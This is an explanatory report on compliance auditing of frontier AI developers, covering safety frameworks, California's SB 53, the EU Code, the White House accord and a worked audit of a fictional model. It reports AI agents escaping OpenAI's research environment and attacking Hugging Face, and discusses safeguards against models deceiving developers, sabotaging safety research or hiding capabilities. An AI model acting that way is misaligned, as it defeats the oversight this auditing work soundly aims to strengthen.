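# Compliance auditing of frontier AI systems as a way to detect unsafe deployments

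## What a compliance audit is and what it is meant to find

A compliance audit is a systematic, evidence-based check of whether an organisation meets stated rules, and it ends in a reported conclusion. This is narrower than the everyday meaning of "audit", which affects what an auditor could catch. Such checks are routine in banking, aviation and nuclear power but new to frontier developers, the companies that build general-purpose AI systems at or near the highest current level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Six American companies have agreed under a White House accord to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. No standard yet exists for what a rigorous AI audit involves, according to Krywko (September 2026) in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier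 AI development?*

### The parts of an audit

The vocabulary of compliance auditing comes from outside AI. ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization, contains definitions that fit almost any industry. A criterion is a requirement against which the auditor compares the evidence, such as a law, a contract, an industry standard or the organisation's own policy. Evidence is any verifiable record, statement of fact or other information relevant to the criterion. A finding is the result of comparing the evidence with the criterion, and it states whether the criterion is met. The auditor considers all the findings together to reach a conclusion, which goes into a report.

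Suppose a developer promises in its written policy that, before customers can use any model, staff will test its final version for the ability to help make biological weapons. The auditor finds from the test logs and training records that staff tested a version from three weeks before launch and then trained the model further. The auditor reports that the developer broke its promise for this release and gives the dates that prove it.

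The biological weapons test in the example is an evaluation, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines broadly as any activity that measures or characterises AI systems or the organisations that run them. Checking the company's stated test date against the logs is verification, an attempt to confirm whether one specific claim is true. An auditor may do a lot of both, but the work becomes a compliance audit when the auditor measures the results against a criterion and formally concludes whether the company met it.

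Some writers use "audit" much more broadly. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to judge a developer against industry best practice as well as against its rules and claims. They propose four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence each audit deserves. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) lists compliance as one of six possible targets for an AI auditor. The other five include a system's reliability after release, its resistance to attack and its effects on whole populations.

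In certification, an independent body audits an organisation against a published standard and issues a certificate if it finds that the organisation conforms. Anthropic holds a certificate for ISO 27001, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025). That standard covers how a company manages information security, so the certificate does not show whether staff tested the right version of a model.

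An internal audit can use the same method as an external one, but the organisation carries it out itself or commissions it for its own purposes. A third-party auditor comes from outside and has no stake in the result. Internal teams usually see more, but they work for a company that wants to launch its product. Brundage and colleagues warn of pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early to meet a release date.

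Homewood and colleagues use "compliance review" for an outsider's check of whether a company follows its own policy, and keep "audit" for legal obligations and more formal work. That distinction has since blurred, because California's *SB 53* (2025), a law on the most capable AI models, requires large frontier developers to comply with the safety policies they write. A developer that breaks its own safety policy can now also violate state law.

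### Safety frameworks and deployment

The policy in the example is a safety framework, a developer's written policy that sets out which capabilities in a model trigger which tests, safeguards and decisions. A safeguard is any measure that reduces the risk from a model, such as a filter on its answers or protection against theft. Homewood and colleagues describe the main purpose of these frameworks as keeping the risks of developing and deploying frontier systems to an acceptable level, and they counted twelve companies with a published framework by May 2025. The frameworks mostly concern catastrophes involving chemical or biological weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, and AI systems that escape human control. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of contributing to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident of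 certain listed kinds.

Two definitions of a frontier developer differ, but the largest companies meet both. Brundage and colleagues define the frontier by performance, and include any general-purpose system no more than a year behind the best. The California law sets a threshold of 10^26 arithmetic operations used in training, and its heavier duties apply only to developers with annual revenues above 500 million dollars.

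Deployment means putting a model to real use. A model is deployed externally when customers or the public use it, and internally when the developer's own staff and systems do. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, distinguish internal deployment from development by whether the system is already doing work for the company or staff are still building it.

Models deployed inside a company often run with fewer restrictions than those offered to customers, even though the users are employees whom the company knows. Kwon and Casper describe "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, and internal systems that can write experimental code or start training other models, which an outside customer's chatbot cannot do. The most advanced systems will also reach internal users first, according to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on internal deployment.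 Withholding a model from customers does not by itself stop anyone inside the company from using it. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources who see the gap between AI's power and human control widening dangerously fast.

Rules do not always define "deploy" this broadly. SB 53 defines it as making a model available to a third party and covers internal use in separate clauses. An auditor who relied only on that definition would miss internal use, which is the part of deployment that outsiders see least.

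### Two senses of "unsafe deployment"

People may call a deployment unsafe because it broke a safety rule, for example if the developer launched a model without running the required tests on its final version. They may also call it unsafe because it is dangerous, meaning that its risk exceeds what the evidence and safeguards justify, whether or not any rule forbids it. This report calls the first a breach and uses "unsafe deployment" only for the second.

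A company can breach a commitment without harming the public, for example if the last three weeks of training taught its model nothing new about pathogens.

More worryingly, a company can follow its own framework and still release an unsafe model. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024), a study of how the US government might notice and handle national security threats from AI, describes a hypothetical company that finds dangerous biological capabilities in a new model and adds safeguards. Its scientists disagree about whether the safeguards will hold, and the executives side with those who think they will. The company then publishes the model's weights, the numerical parameters needed to run a copy. Within a few months somebody finds a cheap way to bypass the safeguards, and the model can now help people make weapons. The company could have complied with its framework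 at every step.

A compliance auditor looks directly only for breaches of the company's framework. A separate assessment, which Homewood and colleagues call an adequacy review, examines whether the framework, and the way the company implements it, mitigates the risk.

Writing "the deployment must be safe" into the rules would not close the gap, because nobody has specified safety closely enough for auditors to check it. Vadlamani and colleagues contrast safety with fairness, for which some regulations contain a measurable test, such as the American "four-fifths rule" on how far selection rates may differ between groups. They observe that much safety research assumes people know unsafe behaviour when they see it, a criterion of little use to an auditor.

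Even measurable criteria can conflict, so analysts who start from different ones can reach opposite verdicts from the same data. Vadlamani and colleagues cite the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts have used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that its false alarms fell disproportionately on Black defendants. The developer replied that the tool met a different standard of fairness, under which a given score should mean the same thing for every group.

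A compliance audit is a good way to find unsafe deployments only to the extent that the rules cover the actual dangers. An auditor who reads test logs and interviews staff may well find a hazard that no rule mentions, but only as a by-product of checking compliance. Accountants have long faced a similar problem, because the public tends to take a clean audit as proof that there was no fraud. Brundage and colleagues call this the "expectations gap", a term from accounting. People could easily make the same mistake with a clean compliance report on an AI company and take it as proof that the company's deployments are safe.

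### Why auditing counts as detection

Prevention keeps harm from arising, detection gets information about a threat to someone who can act on it, and response is the action itself. For example, a filter that blocks questions about nerve agents is prevention. When an auditor discovers that an engineer has switched the filter off, that is detection, and when a manager then takes the model offline, that is response.

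Wasil and colleagues label most of their recommendations to the US government as prevention, detection, response or escalation. Escalation means getting a warning from the official who first hears it to the senior people who can act on it. They label protecting model weights from theft as prevention, and a clearer division of duties between agencies as response. They label "embedded auditors or resident inspectors" only as detection.

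The proposal is that government auditors should work inside companies whose systems have major implications for national security. They would have privileged access to security-relevant information, attend staff meetings regularly and hold regular interviews about safety and security. The model is the resident inspector in the nuclear industry, who is stationed at the plant. (Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since proposed embedded evaluators of a related kind, as Krywko reports.)

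The argument for placing auditors inside AI companies is that employees notice trouble first. Under the federal reporting rules in force when Wasil and colleagues wrote, a developer had to share the results of its safety tests. If staff noticed alarming abilities halfway through training, outside any formal test, the company had no duty to tell anyone. In one of the paper's scenarios, an AI system speeds up a company's research tenfold, and worried employees do not know which official to call or whether that official would take them seriously. They could at least report their concerns to an auditor working on site.

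This reasoning relies on scenarios and analogies with other industries, and it does not show how often an embedded auditor would hear the warning. These auditors would also have a wider brief than compliance, since they would look for threats whether or not the company had broken a rule. The label still fits a compliance audit, because the auditor produces knowledge.

An audit finding therefore does not prevent harm by itself. If the auditor in the example reports before the launch, the company can still run the missing test and may prevent an unsafe deployment. If the report comes six months later, the company can only respond to what has already happened. For a model with public weights, there may be little it can do, because nobody can recall the copies. Auditing does have one direct preventive effect. Homewood and colleagues cite research in which employees tended to perform better when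 they expected an audit. That effect presumably weakens if staff come to think that the auditor would miss a breach.

### Why public documents are not enough

Outsiders can learn a fair amount about a model that is on the market. Users complain, researchers and competitors probe it, and journalists write about the results. A model used only internally generates no such signals, as Kwon and Casper point out, and the public learns what the company decides to disclose.

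Published documents only partly close the gap. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and, with each new model, summaries of their risk assessments and the results. Developers may redact what they need to in order to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and they send summaries of the risks from internal use to a state office confidentially. Some of this secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed account of how a model could help somebody make a pathogen would itself help that person. But it leaves readers without the information they need to judge compliance. Brundage and colleagues observe that public information rarely gives the exact conditions of a test or shows whether the company softened or withheld bad results.

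Opinions differ on how far the state can make up for this. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) present the law as a bargain in which companies design and disclose their own practices and government bodies have the power to verify their claims. Kwon and Casper consider the verification side weak because the state receives summaries of internal risk rather than the underlying evaluation data, and they find no independent verification mechanism in the law. Homewood and colleagues say that companies' own directors and senior managers may also not know whether staff are following the framework.

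In the imaginary release, the developer could truthfully report that, before launch, staff had tested whether the model gave help with biological weapons. Readers could not tell from that statement that the staff had tested an earlier version, not the one released. The training records would show this, but they stay inside the company unless it lets an auditor see them.

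## The rules an auditor checks against

An auditor who can see a company's training records still needs rules to compare them with. As of December 2026, the rules for frontier developers come mainly from five sources: the developers' own safety frameworks, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, the safety and security chapter of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. None of the five legally requires a developer to have an outsider audit its compliance.

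| Source of rules | What a developer must do | Outside audit | Who enforces it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks | Whatever it has promised | Only if it promises one | The developer itself, and California for large developers | In use, with frequent revisions |
| SB 53 | Publish a framework, follow it and report serious incidents | Not required | California's Attorney General | In force since January 2026 |
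| RAISE Act | Much the same, with faster incident reports | Not required | New York's Attorney General | Signed, takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU Code, safety and security chapter | Assess and limit severe risks, and report to the EU's AI Office | Outside tests of most models, but no compliance audit | European Commission, under the AI Act | In use, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| White House accord | Set up four layers of controls and audits | Yes | Nobody | Voluntary, first deadline 31 December 2026 |

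### What makes a criterion auditable

A promise to "take safety seriously" is useless to an auditor because it is almost impossible to break. A good criterion would lead two competent auditors who saw the same evidence to the same finding. It usually specifies who is responsible, an act that leaves evidence, a threshold for when the duty applies or how much is enough, and a date.

The imaginary developer's promise, that staff would run the biological weapons test on the final version of any model before launch, meets this standard fairly well. The test leaves logs, the duty applies to every model, and the launch date sets the deadline. But "staff" could be anyone, so if nobody ran the test, each team can blame another. "Final version" is also ambiguous. If engineers adjust a filter the evening before launch without changing the model itself, it is unclear whether that counts as a new version.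 The auditor has to choose an interpretation, and the company will prefer the one under which it complied. A more specific promise would make the head of testing responsible for running a listed set of tests on the exact weights due for release, within the seven days before launch, and for signing the results.

A missing threshold does more damage than a vague job title, because the company then decides for itself whether the duty ever arose. Without a deadline, the company is never late. If the rule only requires the company to "consider" something, one line in meeting minutes may be enough to comply.

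Tight wording also has drawbacks. The science of testing models is young, so a company that commits to a number today may find next year that it picked the wrong one. Tight wording also gives prosecutors and critics something to hold the company to. A developer that writes "we will" takes a legal risk that its competitor avoids by writing "we may", and that risk matters more now that a state can fine companies for breaking their own frameworks.

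### What developers have promised

Companies began to publish safety frameworks in September 2023, and sixteen agreed to do so at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Each company chose its own wording, so the frameworks vary a good deal.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed reading of that wording. The team, from the research group SaferAI, scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process. Scores run from 0%, for a practice the framework does not mention, to 100%, for one that meets the highest standard.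 Discretionary phrases such as "we may consider" scored lower than firm commitments. Two researchers split the first scoring, and two others checked it for consistency.

The scores were low, with a median of 18%. Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere came last with 8%. Stelling and colleagues chose an ambitious benchmark and point out that AI companies have had far less practice at this than airlines or nuclear plants. But a developer that copied the best clause any of the twelve companies had written on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

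Seven of the twelve companies in the study scored 0% for involving internal auditors. The median score for having a dedicated risk executive was also 0%, and the median for risk governance as a whole, which includes auditing, was 20%. Among the companies that have now promised the White House to hire outside auditors, Anthropic scored 49% on governance, OpenAI 35%, Nvidia 23%, xAI 16%, Meta 15% and Google DeepMind 12%. Some of these companies will be adding auditors to their procedures almost from scratch.

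As Stelling and colleagues acknowledge, these scores measure documents, and a company may do more or less than it has written down. They mention that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual public summary of a model's tests and limits, although its framework committed the company to sharing evaluation results. They also gave credit for a commitment without judging its quality, so a company could score well by promising an outside audit and then choose an auditor who lacked skill or independence. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, which came third in the sample. Several frameworks have changed since the scoring. Anthropic issued a new version of its main policy in February 2026, and OpenAI published an additional framework in May.

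Even so, the study gives a fair idea of what an auditor would face. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it will accept, and many thresholds use words like "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. The frameworks often leave unclear who makes the final decision or has a veto. An auditor checking such a framework clause by clause would probably reach no finding on many clauses, because no evidence could show whether the company had kept them.

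### How California made the promises binding

SB 53 makes each large developer's framework binding but lets the company decide what it contains. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Tyler Johnston, who runs The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies: "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are."

The law does add some duties with fixed content, and these easily pass the test for an auditable criterion. An auditor could check most of them by comparing dates with deadlines. A large frontier developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are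 in imminent danger of death or serious injury. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, although a reasonable statement made in good faith is exempt.

The duty to follow the framework is much harder to audit, because it is only as clear as the framework. Stelling and colleagues observe that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation. Since companies can revise their frameworks, the auditor must also determine which version applied on the day of a release.

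Only the Attorney General can sue, for up to a million dollars per violation. The framework must describe the company's approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures to reduce them, but the law does not require the company to hire outside assessors or auditors.

California nearly adopted a stricter rule in SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2026. The auditor would have checked compliance with the act, listed any breaches and assessed the company's internal controls. The company would have published a redacted copy of the report and given the Attorney General the full text on request. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost and took too little account of how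 people would use them. He signed SB 53 a year later.

An incident in July 2026 exposed a gap in the newer law, SB 53. Agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of the company's research environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, for about two and a half days. The incident fell outside SB 53's rules on disclosure and enforcement, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, which cites reporting by Politico. This is probably because the law counts a loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury.

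California Attorney General Rob Bonta served a subpoena on OpenAI in September and sued in November, as his office announced in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). The office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* instead invokes the state's general laws on unfair competition and nuisance. The state alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, and ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. No court has yet ruled on these allegations. If they are true, an auditor who checked only OpenAI's incident reports against SB 53 could have found no violation.

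### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act will duplicate much of this. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it to follow California's law closely. Large developers will have to publish a framework and follow it. They will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with the usual 15 days in California. The state's Attorney General will be able to seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so an auditor would not check a December 2026 release against it.

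The European rules specify in more detail what a developer must do, and they have a more powerful enforcer. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". The act presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Companies can show that they comply with those duties by following the voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. A company that declines to sign the code, as Meta did, must show compliance some other way.

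Signatories to the safety and security chapter write a framework and assess each model against it. By the time a model reaches the market, they give a report on it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. They must also have independent outside evaluators test the model, unless it is about as safe as one that has already passed such an assessment, or they have looked for a suitable evaluator and found none. The evaluators test what the model can do and how well its safeguards hold, but the code does not require them to check whether the company kept all its other commitments.

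At least once a year, the company must assess its own adherence to its framework, including any departures and the reasons for them, and send the result to the AI Office. This would help an auditor, because a company that reports three departures and conceals a fourth has made a specific false statement that someone can check.

The Commission can demand documents and test a model itself or through independent experts it appoints. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For a company with revenues in the tens of billions, that is a far larger threat than a million dollars per violation. But the Commission chooses when to use these powers, so a developer can go through many releases without any outside check of its compliance as a whole.

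### The White House accord

The accord is the only one of the five that includes an outside audit for every participant. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX. Free Press Journal's *Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026) quotes the text, in which each company commits to four layers of control:

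1. Internal controls that monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models (roughly, whether they behave as their developers intend) during training and deployment. These cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and they should also ensure that models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
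3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these people and oversees the repairs.

The September text had no dates. In early December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on deadlines, which Stan lists. Each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have the board committee meet by the same date to review compliance.

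Hiring an auditor by 31 December is a clear criterion because the companies are named, the contract is observable and the date is fixed. The auditor's work after that is much less definite. Stan points out that nothing sets a date for finishing it, so a company could sign a contract on the last day, wait two years for the first report and miss no deadline.

The auditors are also due a month before the minimum standards they would presumably audit against, which is an odd order. Arriving early could help if they spot weak standards in draft, but they would then be judging rules they had helped to write.

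The auditor's job is somewhat unclear. The accord has the auditor assess the company's controls, but the White House's December statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, described someone hired "to monitor model safety", which sounds more like continuous surveillance of the models. The words "auditor or evaluator" in the original text could also allow a company to hire a specialist to test its models and never have anyone examine its conduct. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary from within the auditing trade, calls for rules for auditors, which the accord lacks.

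"Operating as intended" is a weak standard when the company decides what is intended. If a developer designs a monitoring system to review one in a hundred of its agents' actions, and the system does so, an auditor could truthfully report that the control works as intended even though the other ninety-nine go unreviewed.

Nobody can penalise a company for ignoring the accord, as PYMNTS emphasises in *AI Giants Sign Safety Pact With No Teeth* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding". The signatories did allow for something firmer, writing that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations", according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Until that happens, a company that breaks the accord risks embarrassment and the displeasure of the White House. This may matter to firms that depend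 on federal goodwill, but it is hard to say how much.

### Taking the step and getting the result

A rule can require a step, such as installing a filter before launch, or a result, such as a filter that users cannot bypass by asking in another language. Meeting the first kind of rule is procedural compliance, and meeting the second is substantive adequacy. All five sources mix the two kinds of rule.

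The EU code explicitly separates two questions in the yearly review, whether the company adhered to its framework and whether the framework is adequate for the risks. Most other rules combine them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its main safety policy, bars the release of a model rated "high" in a risk area until the company has put safeguards in place to mitigate the risk, according to Fortune (2026). An auditor can check records to see whether there were safeguards on the release date, but whether they mitigated the risk enough is a technical judgement on which experts could differ.

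Part of that judgement can be turned into something an auditor can check. The method that Stelling and colleagues use as their benchmark pairs a measure of risk with a measure of control. For example, if a model scores above a set level on a test of dangerous ability, its filter must block at least a set share of harmful requests. An auditor can check both numbers, but the required share is arbitrary unless someone shows that a filter which meets it keeps the danger within what the company has said it will accept.

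Developers seem to find this part the hardest. Copying the best existing clauses would give a company a score of 75% in the study's section on risk governance, but only 39% in the section on risk analysis and evaluation, which includes the paired measures. Stelling and colleagues suggest that governance can borrow from long practice in other industries, while methods for analysing AI risk may still be under development. So for the next few years, auditors will probably have much better criteria for judging whether a company followed its procedures than for judging whether the procedures made anyone safer.

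### A hard case: GPT-5.3-Codex

Even a procedural question can be difficult when the rules are loosely worded. In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework. Within days The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the framework and therefore SB 53, an accusation that could have led to the first test of the new law. Nolan (2026) reported both sides in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

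OpenAI had put some safeguards in place, including automated monitoring and restricted access to the most advanced abilities. The complaint was about safeguards that seemed to be missing, which protect against the model itself deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do.

The disputed passage of the framework covers when a company must have those protections. The Midas Project read it as requiring them for any model that reaches "high" in cybersecurity. OpenAI read it as requiring them only when high cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. The quoted phrase comes from the safety report OpenAI published with the model. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said the report was meant to clarify it.

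OpenAI had classed the model as high and released it. On The Midas Project's reading, this means OpenAI broke its promise if the protections were absent, whether or not the model was autonomous.

OpenAI's reading leads to a second, factual dispute over whether GPT-5.3-Codex was capable of long-range autonomy. The company said the model had gone through its full testing and governance process and had not shown this ability. It based this on proxy evaluations, which measure something related to the ability in question, and on the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. But it also said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI therefore could not prove the ability was absent, especially since an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

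OpenAI handled two similar uncertainties differently. In the safety report, it treated the model as high in cybersecurity as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. It also lacked definitive evidence on autonomy, but there it treated the model as below the threshold. The difference may be justified, since the proxy tests could have been reassuring. An auditor would want to know whether the framework had a rule for cases without definitive evidence, because without one the company can decide each case as it likes.

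A company may reasonably explain what it meant by a clumsy sentence, and outsiders should not assume that the strictest reading is correct. But OpenAI gave its explanation only when it released the product. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release, and Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The timing is the strongest part of the complaint, because when a company settles the meaning of a rule at the moment it needs to pass, outsiders cannot tell whether it applied the rule or adjusted it.

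The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation when Nolan asked, and no official finding on the complaint is publicly known, so there is still no authoritative reading of the passage. An auditor engaged before the release could have asked OpenAI to write down its interpretation before the autonomy tests. Without a written interpretation, the fairest finding might have been that the criterion was too unclear to support a conclusion, which would at least have given the board a reason to rewrite it.

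The Midas Project's next complaint, in September, is based on clearer language. OpenAI's additional framework, published in May, commits the company to assess each new model for four kinds of risk (cyber offence, chemical to nuclear weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and to assign it a tier from one to three for each. Forlini reports that the published safety documents for three releases since then, the last of them GPT-6 Astra, contain no tiers. OpenAI said that it was confident it complied with SB 53 and that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

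This rule states who must do what, on what scale and when, and anyone can look for the tiers in the documents. But an outsider can establish only that OpenAI did not publish them. Its staff may have assigned tiers to every model and kept them in an internal file, or they may never have done the assessment.

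## What an auditor examines in a release

An auditor with access to OpenAI's internal files could probably find out in an afternoon whether its staff had assigned the missing tiers. Most questions about a release take longer, because the evidence is spread across several places and includes things staff remember but never wrote down. To show where an auditor would look, this section gives the imaginary developer from the earlier example a name and some dates.

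Call the company Larkfield and its model Lark 3. Staff began using Lark 3 on 20 July 2026, ran the biological weapons test on 25 August, trained the model further until 8 September and offered it to customers on 15 September. Larkfield's safety framework makes five promises:

- Staff test every model within 30 days of its first use inside the company, and test the final version before customers can use it.
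- If a model scores 50% or more on the test, only vetted customers may use it.
- A filter for questions about biological weapons screens every customer conversation.
- The head of testing and the board's safety committee approve each release in writing before launch.
- Nobody gets access to the weights without a colleague's approval.

The auditor arrives in October and works through nine steps.

### Which models and which rules

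The auditor first lists every model and version in use. Larkfield's register has three: the public chatbot, a smaller and cheaper version of it, and one adapted for a pharmaceutical company. The auditor also checks the register against records of which teams used the company's chips, since an unregistered model is probably also untested. The records include a large job that matches nothing in the register. An engineer explains that it is a coding agent, built on Lark 3 with its refusals removed, which about forty colleagues have used since 1 August. Nobody has tested it, so Larkfield has broken its first promise.

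Outsiders have started to examine such internal systems. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a four-week pilot assessment of the risk that AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would act against their developers' intentions.

Next, the auditor establishes which version of the safety framework applied on each date, using dated copies, the change log and the minutes of the meeting that adopted each change. Larkfield adopted a new version on 10 September, five days before the launch, that raised the test threshold from 50% to 55%. The auditor therefore has to judge the company's August decisions against the old version and the launch against the new one. The auditor should also ask who proposed the change, and when.

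Frequent revision is normal. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) went from version 3.0 to 3.3 between February and May 2026, according to the company's list of versions (Anthropic, 2026), and reached version 3.4 on 8 July. Small edits can change what an auditor must check. In May 2025 Anthropic amended a footnote about its ASL-3 security standard, a set of protections against theft for its more dangerous models. The standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats it covered, but from 14 May it excluded sophisticated insiders in general. An auditor then no longer had a criterion for checking whether Anthropic had guarded its models against a skilled rogue employee.

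### Tests and thresholds

In the third step, the auditor checks that staff ran the required tests on time. Larkfield had until 19 August to test Lark 3, but according to the log on the test server, staff ran the test on 25 August, six days late. The auditor uses the log rather than a summary report because people write summary reports afterwards and may copy in the planned date. This step does not assess the quality of the test, which is harder to judge.

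A developer can fall short of its own safety policy. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy and disclosed that it had finished its most recent evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. It also reported that some tests had lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability, and that tests in one area did not establish the safety margin the policy called for. Anthropic concluded that these lapses posed minimal risk, and it extended the interval between tests to six months so that staff would not have to rush.

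The company itself found the lapses, judged how serious they were and rewrote the rule. The new rule may have been sensible, and few companies publish such lapses. Larkfield's auditor would report the six days as a breach and leave the board to decide whether the deadline was too tight.

Fourth, the auditor traces how the company decided whether the model had crossed a threshold. The auditor needs the raw results, every draft of the report on them, the messages between testers and managers, and an interview with whoever made the decision. Larkfield's report of 28 August gives a score of 48%, just under the threshold at the time. The raw results include a second run, with better prompting, that scored 53%. An early draft included both scores, and a tester objected in a message when the higher one was removed.

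The auditor cannot call the launch a breach of the rule on vetted customers, because even 53% was below the new threshold of 55%. The auditor can report that the August decision left out contrary evidence, and that the company raised the threshold 13 days later. There may be an innocent explanation, such as a fault in the second run, but someone at Larkfield should have written it down.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator thezvi (2026) expects frontier developers in general to change a threshold, or find another way to ignore the crossing, if a model technically crosses it in a way that seems harmless. The commentator also expects them to act with care when a model is obviously risky but technically below the threshold, but would still prefer them to honour the thresholds they set.

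METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the nearest real equivalent to this step. When it reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models, METR (2025) received the unredacted report, a draft critique by an internal Anthropic team, and the internal evidence behind Anthropic's decision that Claude Opus 4 had not passed the company's autonomy threshold. With material like this, an outsider can retrace a decision and disagree with it. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 report that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the report did not adequately support that conclusion.

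In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A developer can therefore assess the risk correctly but still misjudge whether its models have crossed its own threshold.

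An auditor may be unable to reach a firm finding on some thresholds. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had crossed one of its thresholds for automated AI research, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than the company would like. In such cases, an auditor may be able to check little more than whether the people deciding saw all the evidence and recorded their reasons.

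### What customers actually get

The fifth step is to confirm that the promised safeguards run on the live service. A simple method is to compare the number of conversations Lark 3 handled in September with the number the filter screened. They differ by 4%. The auditor then tries every route a customer could use, sending harmless stand-in requests that the filter should block. The filter blocks them on the website but not on the service for submitting requests in bulk, because an engineer built that service before the filter existed and nobody connected the two.

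Gaps in safeguards can go unnoticed for months. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of the company's classifiers, the automated filters that screen conversations. Anthropic then revised upward its past assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though the rating stayed no higher than "low".

The more a developer writes about its safeguards, the more an auditor can test. In October 2024 Anthropic described four planned layers of protection, and each would leave evidence:

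1. Access controls, which let the company relax its filters for trusted partners. The auditor can ask for the list of partners and the file on how staff vetted each one.
2. Classifiers that screen questions and answers as they appear. These produce logs, and the auditor can send test requests.
3. Slower monitoring that looks for threats after the conversation. The auditor can pick some flagged conversations and ask what staff did about them.
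4. Rapid response to jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model past its safeguards. The auditor can compare the date staff learned of each trick with the date they fixed it.

Anthropic called these descriptions non-binding. An auditor could use them to decide where to look, but could not report a missing layer as a breach.

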